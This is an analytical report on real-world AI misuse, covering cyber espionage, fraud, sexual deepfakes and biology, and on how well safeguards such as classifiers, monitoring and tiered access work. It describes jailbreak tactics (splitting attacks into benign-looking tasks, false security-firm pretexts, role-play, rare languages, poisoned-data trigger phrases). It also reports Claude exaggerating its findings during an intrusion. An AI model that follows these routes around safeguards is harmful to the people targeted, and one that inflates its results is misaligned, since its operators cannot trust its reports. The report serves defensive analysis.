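The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

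The operators used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software. They connected it to widely available hacking tools and built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences.

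In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and, after a human had approved the attack, exploring the systems behind the flaw. The human's work took two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. No person types that fast, so the evidence for automation is good. The percentage is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain what counts as a unit of tactical work, and people still chose the targets and decided which data to take. Anthropic also named no victims and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their networks.

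Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, which slowed the operators down because they had to check its results. The techniques were mostly standard, and AI's contribution was labour, which a well-funded state group could presumably have hired. The bigger worry was that people with far less money would copy the method.

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist also put tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data into a search engine where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

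In another case, criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all of their hacking. They broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

Misuse usually needs no break-in, but both of these cases involved stolen API keys, secret codes that let software use a model and charge the account holder. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. The ShinyHunters affiliates took keys from their victims and switched their own attacks over to them, which saved money and made the traffic look like the victim's. The keys came from Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic says the thieves never got into its own systems.

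A third operator, which Anthropic connects to Russian state espionage, used AI agents to rewrite its malicious programs whenever a security product recognised them, until the product no longer did. New detection rules used to force attackers to spend time and money changing their programs. If attackers can automate those changes, they need much less of both.

Anthropic says the attacks use familiar methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords, phishing and exploiting devices that hadn't been updated. It also says that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. The degree of automation is therefore a poor guide to the damage, though automation does help one person attack many victims at once.

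Google has reported similar findings. In May 2026 it reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw before the software's maker has a fix. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented that. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a break-in at an organisation's cloud systems that Mandiant investigated and Google made public in September. The intruder had assembled a group of AI agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. This case is useful support for Anthropic's account because the investigation began with an intrusion rather than with a model provider's logs.

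OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that offenders were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous groups of agents. The two descriptions are compatible, since most of the automated attacks still follow the old steps. But the view that AI only makes hackers a bit more efficient was more accurate in 2025 than it is now.

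### Fraud and impersonation

One of the clearest cases of AI-enabled fraud happened in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee suspected a scam after receiving a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. But the employee then joined a video call with AI-generated fakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

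The loss is well established because the company confirmed the fraud and the police investigated it. AI's contribution is also unusually clear. The employee was suspicious of the written message, which a scammer could have produced without AI, until the fake colleagues removed that suspicion.

National figures are much less clear. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, recorded nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. About 22,000 complaints involved AI in some way, and they accounted for about $893 million, or roughly 4%, of those losses.

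This percentage may be far too low, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages they received, and many never report the crime. It could also be too high, since a complaint might mention AI because a fake investment scheme promised profits from an "AI trading system", whether or not the scammers used AI. Even a perfect count of scams involving AI would not measure the losses caused by AI, because some of those victims would have lost the money anyway.

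Company reports are better at showing how scammers use generative AI. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real, though about three quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep matching and chatting. The studio hired real people to do what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls, which helped convince users that the other profiles were real too.

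Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. A worker sending a message every 30 seconds for eight hours would send 960, so the studio would have needed about 175 such workers every day to match it. The scam is old, but AI removed much of the labor cost. Anthropic could measure the conversations because they ran through its own service, but it did not report how much money the users lost.

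The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the business behind it. Fraud often presents this difficulty, because the same flirtatious message can be harmless or deceptive depending on whether the recipient knows who or what is writing it.

OpenAI has found several scam networks in Cambodia. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes one it found through a lead from WhatsApp. The network's members used ChatGPT to translate messages, write as invented lovers and investment experts, and forge passports and legal notices. Some of their conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, which suggests that some of the scammers were themselves victims of trafficking.

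OpenAI thinks this network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. It doesn't know the total losses and couldn't verify the scammers' references to individual victims losing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an earlier case, a fake dating agency for men in Indonesia that was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Again, the main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. Staff in a criminal business may exaggerate their results to please a boss, so these figures may be too high.

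AI's contribution in these cases was often mundane. Members of another Cambodian network, who posed as lawyers recovering money for fraud victims, used ChatGPT most often for translation. Translation is still very useful to a gang in Cambodia that wants to defraud Americans. But OpenAI found that targeted advertising seemed to drive the success of the Indonesian scam. A model can write a convincing message, but the scammer still has to reach victims and collect their money.

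### Sexual images

The largest documented episode involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easier to edit posted pictures with Grok. Users began replying to photographs of women, and in some cases children, with requests to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly.

In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X over 11 days, or some 190 a minute. It estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group based these figures on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in that period, and used an AI tool to help identify the sexualised ones.

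Sampling error matters little for the larger number but more for the smaller one, which is based on only about 100 sampled images. Chance alone could make the smaller number about a fifth too high or too low.

The definition is a more serious issue. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and didn't examine users' requests, so it couldn't say how many images showed real people who hadn't agreed, and how many showed invented people or came from pictures that were already revealing. Only some of the estimated 3 million sexualised images were serious misuse, but that could still be a very large number. If one in ten showed a real person without consent, there would have been 300,000 such images in 11 days.

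*The New York Times* separately estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. This is about 41%, compared with 65% in the campaign group's estimate, which also included men and children. The difference suggests how much such estimates depend on the method, but both are in the millions. Both teams used images that Grok had posted publicly, so outsiders could, unusually, measure misuse without relying on the company. xAI restricted the feature in January after an international outcry.

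People faked sexual pictures long before generative AI, but making a convincing one used to take time and some skill with editing software. Grok users could make one by typing a sentence, without hacking Grok, and the result appeared under the victim's own post. The harm is also more direct than in the other kinds of misuse. A sexual image of a real person can hurt them as soon as other people see it, whereas a phishing email does no damage unless somebody falls for it.

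The most careful counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts search for such material, assess it against UK law and get it removed. In 2025 they confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 in 2024. About 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe legal category. In January 2026 the charity reported finding sexual images of girls who appeared to be between 11 and 13 years old. The images were on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok.

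The charity counts only what its analysts find and confirm, so its figures are a minimum and depend partly on where they look. But more diligent searching is unlikely to explain a 260-fold increase. The large improvement in video generators in 2025 is a more likely explanation. Offenders can also run and adapt open-weight image models at home, so no company's records would show the full extent of the problem.

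### Biological and chemical weapons

The main question about biological weapons is whether AI helps people do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Models score well on written biology tests, but growing cells or assembling genetic material also takes manual skill, much of which is hard to learn from text.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants had either internet access alone or internet access plus AI models from mid-2025. Between June and August 2025, they attempted tasks that together resembled the process for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many participants completed the core set of tasks.

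5.2% of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI group did not do significantly better on any single task. This is the best direct evidence available that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into capable virologists.

The trial is weaker evidence that the models were no help at all. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, so even if AI had doubled the completion rate, the trial would probably have missed it. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate reduction in success and a large increase.

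The trial also covers models that are now well over a year old. According to Anthropic, tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were far from able to give meaningful help to sophisticated users doing dangerous biological research. In September 2026 the company said it could no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has released its recent models with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic hasn't shown that its newer models would help someone build a weapon, and it describes the safeguards as a precaution. Its judgement also concerns trained scientists, while Hong and colleagues studied novices. A model could be of little use to a novice and still save an expert months of work, so the trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's later judgement and is no reason to dismiss it.

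Anthropic has published five cases of scientists whose work with Claude could support biological weapons development. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this work to its weaker models, and Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help, with data analysis and study design. In another case, a reseller's customer used the more capable Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system.

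Two of the five cases involved toxins, which are part of the history of both chemical and biological weapons. In one, a researcher was building a library of venom components, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers, but the library also included components that cause paralysis. Apart from these cases, there is much less public evidence on AI and chemical weapons than on AI and viruses.

It's debatable whether any of these five cases is misuse. Misuse requires an intention to harm people, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists had one. The same research could lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was suspicious largely because of the context, such as links to a military institute, hidden locations and deliberately vague descriptions. It has understandably withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques, but without them other experts can't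 assess the danger for themselves.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The same report's evidence of intent is much clearer for conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

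## What measures prevent misuse, and how well do they work?

Suppose a person with some training in biology wants a chatbot's help to make a virus more dangerous. The request can lead to harm only if the model has enough knowledge to help, does not refuse, and gives an answer that gets past the developer's filters. The person then has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the virus. Somebody could intervene at any of these steps, though an AI company has little control over the later ones.

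Measures against misuse can act at different points in what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse Chain. Early measures take away capabilities the offender needs, later ones limit the harm, and the last ones respond to it, for example by punishing the offender. AI companies work mostly on the early part of the chain. Their most careful published tests concern biological and chemical weapons, while a scammer who asks for a phishing email faces fewer obstacles.

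### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter first searched for keywords such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained few or none of the keywords and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories, then separated dangerous material from ordinary biology in the rest. Because it examined so few of the documents, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

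Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the full set. The models trained on filtered data scored low on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the models trained on the full set.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of related text, in up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it. Older methods train a finished model to suppress knowledge it has already learned, and an attacker can usually undo them within a few hundred steps. The extra durability matters most for open-weight models.

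These were small models, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered version got half the questions right on a test where guessing gets a quarter. A frontier model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the other biology it learned. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation. Adding another defence helped with that, but nothing O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood attacks that combined several approaches.

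Filtering also removes useful material. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining set. A model trained this way probably isn't much use to a doctor who studies infectious diseases.

Filtering training data suits specialised knowledge that developers can identify and most users never need. It can also work for some images. For example, the developers of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual pictures from their training data. Filtering does little to prevent fraud, because writing a fake email from a bank takes the same skills as writing a real one.

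### Training the model to refuse

If the model has enough knowledge to help with the virus, the next obstacle is its post-training, which rewards it for declining harmful requests. Post-training adds little to the cost of running the model because it needs no extra software afterward, and it can cover any subject, including scams.

Refusal training works poorly against people who try to defeat it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Claude model of the time, without further protection, refused only 14% of a collection of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Newer models may do better. The figure is also a poor guide to how often models refuse plain requests, which are much easier to refuse than ones designed to get through.

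A model also can't tell who is asking. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a question about the most effective ways to hack a particular network, which could come from a criminal or from a professional hired by the network's owner to find its weaknesses. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this uncertainty by telling Claude they worked for security firms.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

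Developers add classifiers that check conversations as they happen. Anthropic's version starts from a constitution, a written set of rules that allows some subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbids others, such as purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a model write example conversations about both kinds of subject, varied them by rewording and translation, and trained the classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the request, and another scores the answer token by token as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through.

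The team invited 405 people to attack an early and very strict version, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. Someone building a weapon would need reliable help with many different steps, so a trick that works only once is much less worrying. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though some participants did extract some harmful information. One apparent winner had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered.

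The strict version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a lighter one. In automated tests, the lighter version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14%. It increased the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the strict version, not the lighter one.

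Testers later found ways past this design, which checked requests and answers separately. In response, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built classifiers that check an answer together with the request that led to it. To reduce computation, they added a probe, a simple calculation that needs almost no extra computing because it uses signals the main model already produces. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the two scores together determine whether to block the answer.

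Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight dangerous questions. A "high-risk flaw" here means a method that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
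| Same, with a cheap first stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The most convincing result is that these classifiers need 3.5% of the computing the earlier design used, so developers have little financial reason to leave them out.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the final system faced the fewest attempts. If it had been as weak as the earlier design, testers would have been expected to find about four high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none by chance roughly one time in nine. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper. Their rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new ideas.

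All these figures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They show that a developer can prevent misuse in a narrow subject fairly well at low cost. The same performance is unlikely on fraud, where a harmful message and a harmless one can be identical.

### What outside testers have found

The results of a developer's own tests depend on how hard its testers try. During development of the 2026 classifiers, bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the version with the low-compute first stage, but expert testers outside the bounty programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system may also have universal jailbreaks that its test missed, since that test also relied on a bounty.

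In June 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, researchers at Amazon got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic took it offline until 1 July.

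Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the researchers bypassed the safeguard without gaining anything dangerous. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, and it says the bypass only let through requests within that margin.

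Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier would block future ones. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging, but Anthropic is summarising a verdict on its own product and gives no numbers. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test the cyber safeguards and had the firm Gray Swan run automated attacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

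Companies have no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is, so they may disagree about which ones are "critical". Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could have shortened the June episode. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so counting jailbreaks without weighing their severity would make every developer look equally bad.

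### Account monitoring and false alarms

A classifier may miss someone who splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Account monitoring can catch this by looking for patterns across many conversations, and the provider can then ban the account. Bans are less effective when criminals use stolen keys or buy access from resellers, because the account is then hard to link to the person using it.

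Monitoring can also produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare, even if the detector is accurate. In a hypothetical service with a billion conversations, 1,000 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 990 malicious conversations and about a million innocent ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

At two minutes per flag, checking them all would take over 33,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 17 people. If the billion conversations all came in one day, the company would need about 4,200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. It would also be showing strangers about a million harmless private conversations. Many would probably concern medicine, security or sex, because those subjects set off the detectors.

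A second detector can help a great deal. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, about 980 malicious conversations and 1,000 innocent ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the flags are correct. But two detectors trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. This is one reason Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with an ordinary classifier. They found that the errors of this pair overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

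The company can also wait for several flags on one account, much as Anderljung and Hazell recommend judging users by their behaviour over many outputs. Suppose the billion conversations come from 100 million accounts with ten each, and 100 accounts are entirely malicious. If false alarms occur at random, only about 12 innocent accounts will get three or more flags, as will nearly all the malicious ones. A team could review that many cases carefully in a day or two.

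In practice, though, false alarms cluster among certain users. A virologist or a penetration tester (someone paid to break into a client's systems) asks alarming questions every day and would be flagged as quickly as a criminal. Counting flags protects innocent users who are flagged only occasionally very well, but it concentrates suspicion on the experts whose work most resembles misuse.

How accurate a misuse detector needs to be depends on what happens after it flags a request. If the request is only sent to a weaker model, a thousand false alarms for each correct flag may be tolerable, since the user loses little and no human reads the conversation. Banning a user or reporting them to the police requires much stronger evidence, and a human should review the case first.

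Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, don't want the AI company to store their conversations. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system for them, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on data in the customer's own cloud storage. By default the customer does any human review itself. This is a sensible way to catch an employee or intruder who misuses a company's account, but it seems less likely to catch misuse that the company's management takes part in.

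### After the answer leaves the service

If the person with the virus project gets an answer despite these measures, they still need materials and equipment. Anderljung and Hazell recommend that companies that make chemicals to order screen those orders and cooperate with the police. For toxins, they think controls outside AI probably matter even more than limits on AI models. Such controls work even if the offender used a model with no safeguards.

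For scams, the later obstacles include email filters. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as many spam emails if companies didn't invest in stopping them. This suggests model providers are often the wrong place to look for protection from phishing. An email service can see that one sender has written to 50,000 strangers, while the model provider may see only a request for a short, polite message.

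Provenance marks are signals in or attached to a piece of content that show where it came from. A text watermark makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Readers don't notice, but a detector can find the pattern if the text is long enough. Anthropic has added a watermark to the output of its newer Claude models under a European code of practice. The watermark carries no information about the user. Anthropic has so far given the detector only to selected groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, so a member of the public who receives a suspicious email can't check it for the watermark.

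A watermark also shows only that a model helped write the text, and people use models to write many legitimate emails. Rewriting the text with another program may remove the watermark. Detectors that work without a watermark can be even less reliable. Anderljung and Hazell mention one from OpenAI that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

Marks are more useful on pictures, where a platform can label or remove a fake before it spreads. Platforms can also compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this works only for images that somebody has already found and recorded. Neither measure undoes the harm once other people have seen a fake sexual picture.

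Companies also share what they learn with each other and with governments. OpenAI found one of the Cambodian scam networks through a lead from WhatsApp, which could see messages that OpenAI couldn't. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Sharing can connect parts of an operation that look harmless separately, and companies need the police to make arrests. It is hard to say how much harm this prevents, because an offender banned by one company may carry on elsewhere. With roughly one correct flag in a thousand, passing on unchecked flags would be irresponsible.

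### The tradeoff between misuse and use

Nearly all of these measures also hinder some legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose two ratios for judging whether a measure is worthwhile.

The value ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the legitimate uses:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

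The targetedness ratio compares how hard the measure hits each group:

(share of misuses it catches ÷ share of uses it wrongly catches) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

The higher the product of the two, the stronger the case for the measure. (They also define targetedness in words, the other way up, but the formula is the version that fits the rest of their argument.)

In the detection example, there is about one misuse for every million uses, and the detector is 990 times as likely to flag a misuse as an innocent conversation. Multiplying the two figures gives a ratio of about 0.001, or one correct flag for every thousand false ones. Whether the detector is worth using then depends on how much harm each correct flag prevents and how much each false one causes.

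If each false flag causes ten cents' worth of annoyance, a million of them cost $100,000, so the detector pays for itself if each of the 990 misuses would have done a little over $100 of damage. If each false flag instead costs an innocent customer $100, perhaps because the company closes their account, each misuse would have to do about $100,000 of damage. A milder response to flags can therefore improve the tradeoff as much as a better detector. These estimates assume that a flag prevents all of the harm, which is optimistic when the offender can turn to another model.

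Anderljung and Hazell expect measures late in the chain to be better targeted, because by then more is known about what the user is doing. They still favour restricting the model itself when the possible harm is very large, later measures are too weak, and the restriction can be reasonably precise. The request about the virus easily meets the first two conditions. Phishing arguably fails the condition of precision, because the provider can't tell a phishing email from ordinary marketing.

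With Fable 5, Anthropic accepted blocking many harmless questions to avoid missing a dangerous one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a weapon maker significant help. Blocked questions went to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

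In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gave no figure for how many the classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguard has become weaker.

The same caution applies to a later improvement in cybersecurity. With Fable 5.1, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this drop came from Anthropic's new policy of letting the public model look for software flaws. Allowing more requests reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling good requests from bad ones.

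### Defenders, researchers and tiered access

Critics object that safeguards block people who protect others. A hospital's security team has to find the same flaws as an attacker, and a vaccine researcher may need to grow the pathogen. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would divert questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Because legitimate users such as hospitals usually follow the rules, safeguards may hinder them more than determined criminals, who can try a jailbreak or a stolen account.

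A common approach is to tier access, with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for people whom the company has checked. The clearest current example is the pair of models that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, at the same price, through one of two verification programmes.

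On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2, the public version, scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. So the safeguards hinder most users very little, at least on that test. But the scores are averages over many sciences and don't measure the effect on virologists, for whom Mythos 5.2 is intended.

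Tiering works together with staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few users first and widens access later. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos models to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity, and then added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had made wider access conditional on building good enough safeguards, and that in a recent test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in Windows. Defenders with early access can find and fix such flaws before attackers have a similar tool, but this head start lasts only until another developer releases a comparable model without the same limits.

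For the most dangerous abilities, tiered access seems better than either blocking everyone or trusting everyone. Instead of guessing about millions of anonymous requests, the provider decides on a smaller number of applicants, who can supply evidence of who they are and what they do.

However, it has been slow to help the people it is meant for. Fable 5 came out in June. Later that summer, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered credits to research labs, but biologists and chemists still had to use weaker models while the company built an access programme with the US government. In September, only a set of American organisations could use the more permissive Mythos 5.1. A large drug company can handle an application process more easily than a student or a volunteer who maintains free software.

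Checking the identity of large numbers of users is also difficult. Anderljung and Hazell suggest borrowing "know your customer" checks from banking and comparing users with lists of known scammers or people under sanctions. When the June export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out all users. A company can vet a few thousand organisations with some care, but it knows little about its ordinary customers.

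Even careful vetting establishes applicants' identities but not their intentions. The researchers in the biology cases that worried Anthropic were trained scientists, and some had links to institutions that might look respectable on an application form. Verified accounts can also be stolen. Anthropic therefore continues to monitor users after approving them, and by default it stores Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

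## Where do security and misuse prevention overlap or conflict?

Vetting users prevents misuse only if nobody else can gain access. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to about 40 large technology firms because it feared hackers would benefit from it. A small group from a private online forum reportedly gained access anyway, through a system meant for Anthropic's outside suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that the company confirmed only that it was investigating. If the story is right, a measure against misuse failed because of a gap in security.

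Security and misuse prevention depend on each other in dealing with jailbreaks, stolen accounts, stolen weights and hijacked agents, but elsewhere they interfere with each other.

### Is a jailbreak a security flaw?

People who call a jailbreak a security flaw argue that an adversary has defeated a control the developer built. Critics reply that the failure often does no harm. In the usual example, which Qi and colleagues describe, a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, but the instructions are too naive to be useful. Qi and colleagues respond that the safeguard is itself a critical property of the system, so defeating it is a security failure whatever the model then writes. They add that studying these attacks on weak models prepares developers for models whose answers are dangerous. Their argument is stronger now than when they made it in 2024, because Anthropic can no longer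 rule out that its models would help trained biologists do dangerous work.

A better objection is that no list can settle in advance which of a chatbot's replies are off limits. In ordinary computer security, a file has a list of accounts that may open it, and if any other account does, everyone can agree that security failed. But a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot has permission to send it text, and the chatbot is supposed to reply. An explanation of how some malware works may be fine for a student and harmful in the hands of a criminal, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a particular answer should have been given.

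Ordinary security flaws and jailbreaks also differ in how they can be repaired. A programmer can correct a faulty file permission and check that the fault is gone. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, that jailbreaks have causes no such correction removes. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, so an attacker can set the two aims against each other, for example by having the model play a character. A model also understands more kinds of text than its safety training covered, so a request that would fail in English may succeed in a less common language. More training makes each trick less likely to work, but a new variation may still succeed.

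It still seems useful to handle jailbreaks with computer security procedures such as private reporting, rewards for finders and severity scores, since none of these requires a fixed boundary, but it would be a mistake to expect a lasting fix. Qi and colleagues recommend evaluating refusal training separately against accidents and against adversaries, because it reduces accidental harm even when a determined attacker can get past it.

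NIST's taxonomy covers jailbreaks by adding a fourth attacker goal for generative AI. The three familiar goals are disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity and compromising private information. Vassilev and colleagues call the fourth "misuse enablement", in which the attacker deliberately gets around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. They class a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's primary user, so a paying customer can count as an attacker.

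The taxonomy doesn't specify which kinds of misuse it covers, since the techniques for defeating a restriction are often the same whatever the attacker's goal. Its misuse enablement category includes only cases where someone defeats a restriction, so it excludes a scammer who asks for a phishing email and gets one without having to circumvent anything. By this measure, a developer could eliminate misuse enablement by removing all its safeguards, even though scammers could then do more harm. A security team can use the taxonomy to classify the ways its controls fail, but not to measure how much misuse occurs.

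The person who attacks a model may also be different from the person who misuses it. Vassilev and colleagues describe how someone who poisons the training data could plant a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak. Anyone who learned the phrase could then use it.

### Stolen access and Storm-2139

Microsoft's case against the group it calls Storm-2139 began in late July 2024, when the company's staff noticed somebody using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised pictures of celebrities with an AI image generator. They revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon turned up on an anonymous message board. The group had collected keys that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had left exposed in public.

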